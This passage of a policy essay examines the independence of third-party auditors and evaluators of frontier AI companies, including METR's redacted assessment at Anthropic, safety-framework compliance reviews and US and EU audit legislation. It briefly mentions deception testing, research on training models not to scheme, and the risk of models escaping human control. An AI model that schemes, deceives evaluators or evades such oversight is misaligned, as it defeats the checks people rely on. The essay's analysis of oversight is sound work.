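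Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, began in 2023 with philanthropic money and sponsorship from Rethink Priorities, a research charity. It also collaborates with companies whose models it tests, and in 2025 it published joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Collaboration gives Apollo expertise and access that an outsider would lack, but also a reason to protect its relationships with the companies. Still, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against releasing it. The public learned this from Anthropic's system card in May 2025. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the advice, but the company controlled the announcement.

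### Government testers

Government institutes don't depend on developers for payment, because taxpayers fund them. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can also draw on state expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors may not be able to hire.

Testing institutes have depended on companies to volunteer their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review frontier AI. An institute that companies can refuse has some of the same reasons to please them as an auditor who wants its contract renewed.

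Governments have interests too. They buy AI systems, and they may want their own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. A new administration can also change what its testers look for or whether they publish. Semafor reports that organisations on the left and the right asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework that it had declined to make public. A government tester may be independent of the company and still publish nothing that the public can check. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and they favour private auditors partly so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

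### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

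A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when the evaluators rely on the company for every document they read.

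Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, under which Accenture trains its staff to use Claude and sells related services to clients. A firm that earns money from a product's success would not ordinarily count as a third party, though Accenture may well do careful work.

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the embedding plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to have access to people, described how it might happen. The auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and soon find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to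 stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Chiodo's two demands conflict somewhat, since an auditor who talks to staff every day will get to know them. The best compromise is probably to keep the access but limit how long each auditor stays. Bank regulators rotate the examiners they station inside large banks for this reason. An evaluator could also let colleagues who never entered the building decide what the evidence supports.

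### The redacted assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was an early test of the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

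The table sets the assessment beside the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Question | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A central pool | METR's own funders; Anthropic supplied free tokens |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who sets the scope? | The state's audit rules | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could refuse requests |
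| Who controls publication? | The auditor reports to the regulator and the plant | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |
| Who checks the work? | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | Readers, using what Anthropic did not redact |

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

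Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might teach competitors to speed up their own research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The second reason deserves some weight, because the evidence concerned what makes AI research faster, and publishing it might have sped up the race that Amodei wanted to slow. But readers cannot tell whether this concern or commercial value decided a particular redaction. Edwards had predicted in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

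Anthropic does not seem to have suppressed unfavorable findings. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, so outsiders could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was, or how uncertain. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more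 informative.

Amodei appears to have kept his promise about unfavourable findings, at least for METR's main conclusions. Readers still could not judge whether METR had weighed the evidence well, and its own staff did not all agree. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of reliance a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. This would also show which evaluators are good, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is more willing to accept it in this case.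 He would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none, and he wants Congress to obtain the full version.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with redacted reports for the public and complete ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with both versions could check whether each redaction fits the reason given for it. That check would help more than a company's promise to limit its redactions, if the regulator had staff who understood the reports.

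### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop audited companies from paying their auditors directly. Philanthropists can pay instead, as they do for METR, but their money is limited and they have their own views about AI. A common pool funded by a levy on developers would be closer to the Gujarat system and could support more auditors. But someone would have to make the developers contribute, and whoever ran the pool would have power over the auditors.

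A revenue cap would let developers keep paying their auditors but limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one of them. Financial auditing uses thresholds of around 10% to 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients under a 10% cap and at least seven under a 15% cap. There may not be that many frontier developers, and one auditor is unlikely to win them all. A large consulting firm could easily meet the cap because it has thousands of other clients, but it may also sell those clients the developer's products. The cap could exclude a specialist while admitting a firm with a bigger conflict of interest.

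Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they would also shrink the already small pool of potential auditors, since many people who understand how a frontier company works learned it at one. A short ban on auditing one's former employer would shrink the pool less than a ban on auditing any developer.

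Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared standard helps an evaluator refuse bad terms, because the company will find it harder to hire another evaluator who accepts them. This works only as long as serious evaluators follow the standard and companies care which evaluator they get.

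Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit body the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI version would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

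The 2002 reform left companies paying their own auditors, though. Duflo and colleagues also note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified for mandatory auditor rotation, without success. As of 2013, the researchers knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. An oversight body can punish an auditor for skipping a required test or hiding a conflict of interest, but it would struggle to punish poor judgment about whether a model might escape human control because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring that risk.

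State lawmakers have proposed parts of such a system. California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Virginia's HB 797 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a state would license or recognise to audit AI developers. California's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and its original version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to get an audit, but it would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to them, so a law of this kind would need to stop developers from choosing their own certifiers.

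## Verifying that developers keep their safety frameworks

An auditor with good access and no conflict of interest still needs something to audit against. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, so many proposals begin with the safety frameworks that developers have written for themselves. Critics who want outsiders to check whether companies follow them argue roughly like this:

1. The company that has to keep a safety framework also writes it, and can rewrite it.
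2. Keeping it may delay a release, so competition rewards a company for reading its own rules loosely.
3. People outside the company usually cannot tell when it has broken a rule.
4. A reviewer with access to its records and staff can.
5. So an independent reviewer should check, and report what it finds.

Companies have rewritten their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of what it publishes. Google DeepMind removed an example figure, a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both changes may have had good reasons, but the companies did not publish any alongside them.

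The evidence on competition is more indirect. Some frameworks judge acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so one company could use another's weak safeguards to excuse its own. The critics' claim that breaches can stay hidden is well supported. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even a company's directors, and employees on unrelated projects, may not know whether it is following its framework. The claim that a reviewer could detect a breach is the weakest part of the argument, because that depends on how the company worded its promises.

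### Following the rules and having good ones

Suppose a developer promises to test, before each release, whether the new model could help someone make biological weapons. In a compliance review, auditors check whether the developer ran the tests on the right model before releasing it. In an adequacy review, they assess whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model and whether the planned safeguards would contain it. A developer could pass the compliance review with a useless test, or break a very strict framework and still be safer than its rivals.

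Whether a company follows its framework is hard to separate in practice from whether the framework is adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for a reviewer to show that a company broke a commitment. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. If compliance reviews become common and nobody checks adequacy, companies will have a reason to make their commitments vaguer.

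### Designing a compliance review

Homewood, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can check one by one. For the biological weapons promise, the controls might include a dated test record, proof that the tested model matches the released one, and the signature of whoever approved the release. Homewood and colleagues also outline three designs for a voluntary review.

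| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and how staff apply procedures |
| Method | Read the framework as it stands | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
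| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist design is cheap, but a developer could easily use it for audit-washing. An accounting firm could read the organisation chart and find serious gaps, and the public might learn only that a review had happened. The middle design seems a more sensible starting point, since interviews and internal reports would be most likely to reveal a breach.

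The main benefit of third-party review is that people tend to follow rules more carefully when they expect someone to check. The paper cites research on auditing in other fields to support this, and evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not told senior managers. A good review also keeps the board informed and gives competitors some assurance that they are not the only ones bearing the burden of safety.

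Reviews also have drawbacks. Employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. Reviews take up managers' time, and some of the cost is the same whatever the scope, which burdens small companies more. A reviewer can leak secrets or store them badly. The paper cites 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is not many for two decades, but the theft of a frontier model could do more harm than most of them. A mistaken review could also unfairly damage a company's reputation or reassure people who should be worried.

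### What companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including external audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on that criterion, at 90%, for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of whether it followed the framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% for saying they might involve outside experts.

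These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company under less scrutiny may find it easier to write ambitious promises, so G42's framework is not necessarily better at preventing harm than Anthropic's. More worryingly, all twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

Some of this has changed. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in the third version of its framework and published a long explanation. METR has since reviewed the substance of Anthropic's risk reports rather than only checking procedure, and Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators that it will not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In December 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to hire external auditors.

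The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it. It argues that a company's own staff know its systems best, that few outside organisations can do the work, and that without technical standards one assessor's results are hard to compare with another's. Few advocates of auditing would disagree, since an auditor who arrives once a year cannot run a company's daily safety work. But the Forum also lets developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, and a company that is interpreting its framework too loosely would probably choose badly.

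### A threshold nearly reached

The Forum suggests that it may be useful for outsiders to repeat the tests when a model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research. A similar case arose at Anthropic in 2026. Its framework has a threshold for how much AI is accelerating progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. METR compared the public and private versions of the report and concluded in November that the public one understated the acceleration.

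METR published its review on November 5. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The review showed the public that "not yet" meant "very nearly". A strict compliance check might have missed this because the public statement was arguably true.

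The review could not settle whether Anthropic had declared the threshold late. The answer depends partly on what its managers expected in August, which documents and interviews might show, and partly on how to measure the speed-up, for which there is no agreed method. It is also unclear whether METR's review prompted the November statement, since Anthropic gave its own reasons. Even a perfect compliance review would not show whether the threshold was in the right place or whether the precautions that followed were enough.

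### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's legislature tried to require audits in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer would have had to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, including whether it followed the protocol. It would also have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used.

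The state's next attempt, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's sponsors removed them to address opponents' concerns. The law that passed in 2025 makes large developers publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

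*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. Critics doubt that this verification will work without auditors. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the state may end up enforcing the law only against fairly egregious conduct. It quotes the statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient" from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The critics are probably right about hidden breaches, since a regulator cannot punish a breach it does not know about, though whistleblowers may reveal some.

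New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* calls the main difference from the other two states' laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three are now law.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to test each such model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators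 there are, but it weakens a company's incentive to search hard. Testing a model also would not necessarily reveal that the company had ignored its safety framework.

### Two kinds of audit in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit developers. The draft called for audits twice a year and shielded the IVOs from liability. It would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

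*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill in July. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates compliance audits from assessments of adequacy. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The table compares these duties with SB 1047 and the EU code.

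| Measure | Who does the checking | How often | Against what | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Independent auditor | Yearly | The bill's safety rules, including the developer's protocol | Redacted report |
| EU code (voluntary) | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | For each covered model | The model's systemic risks | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
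| FRONTIER compliance audit | Third party with no financial interest in the developer | Yearly | The developer's framework | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER adequacy assessment | Licensed IVO | At least every six months | Acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk | Summary and redacted report |

The bill addresses several of the critics' complaints. A government official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that made a major change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The IVO would send its assessment to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress it. The company would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate. Officials could challenge redactions that seemed too broad. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic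 risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that IVOs can update their methods as AI changes. This flexibility leaves IVOs with a very hard judgment. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No established method exists for weighing a small chance of such a disaster against benefits such as faster medical research, so two careful IVOs could easily disagree.

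The bill would give IVOs mixed incentives. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should encourage candour. But very large developers would still choose their own IVO, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Some protection is probably necessary, because few organisations would examine a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the risk of losing the licence as the main deterrent to leniency.

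*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version of the bill still relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The revised bill competes with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would also use IVOs and would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had passed as of December 4, 2026.

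In October, *Politico* published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Not requiring licences would let audits start sooner, which is useful when models improve this fast, but no regulator could then bar a lenient evaluator from auditing. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

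### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration reached a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

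Under the accord, companies whose frameworks barely mentioned an auditor a year earlier also commit to hiring one. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

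The head of an AI assurance firm has also objected that the accord does not define independence. Such firms stand to gain business from a stricter definition, but the objection is sound. Under the accord, a company could apparently hire a consulting firm that also sells the company's products. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would at least bar a compliance auditor with a financial interest in the developer.
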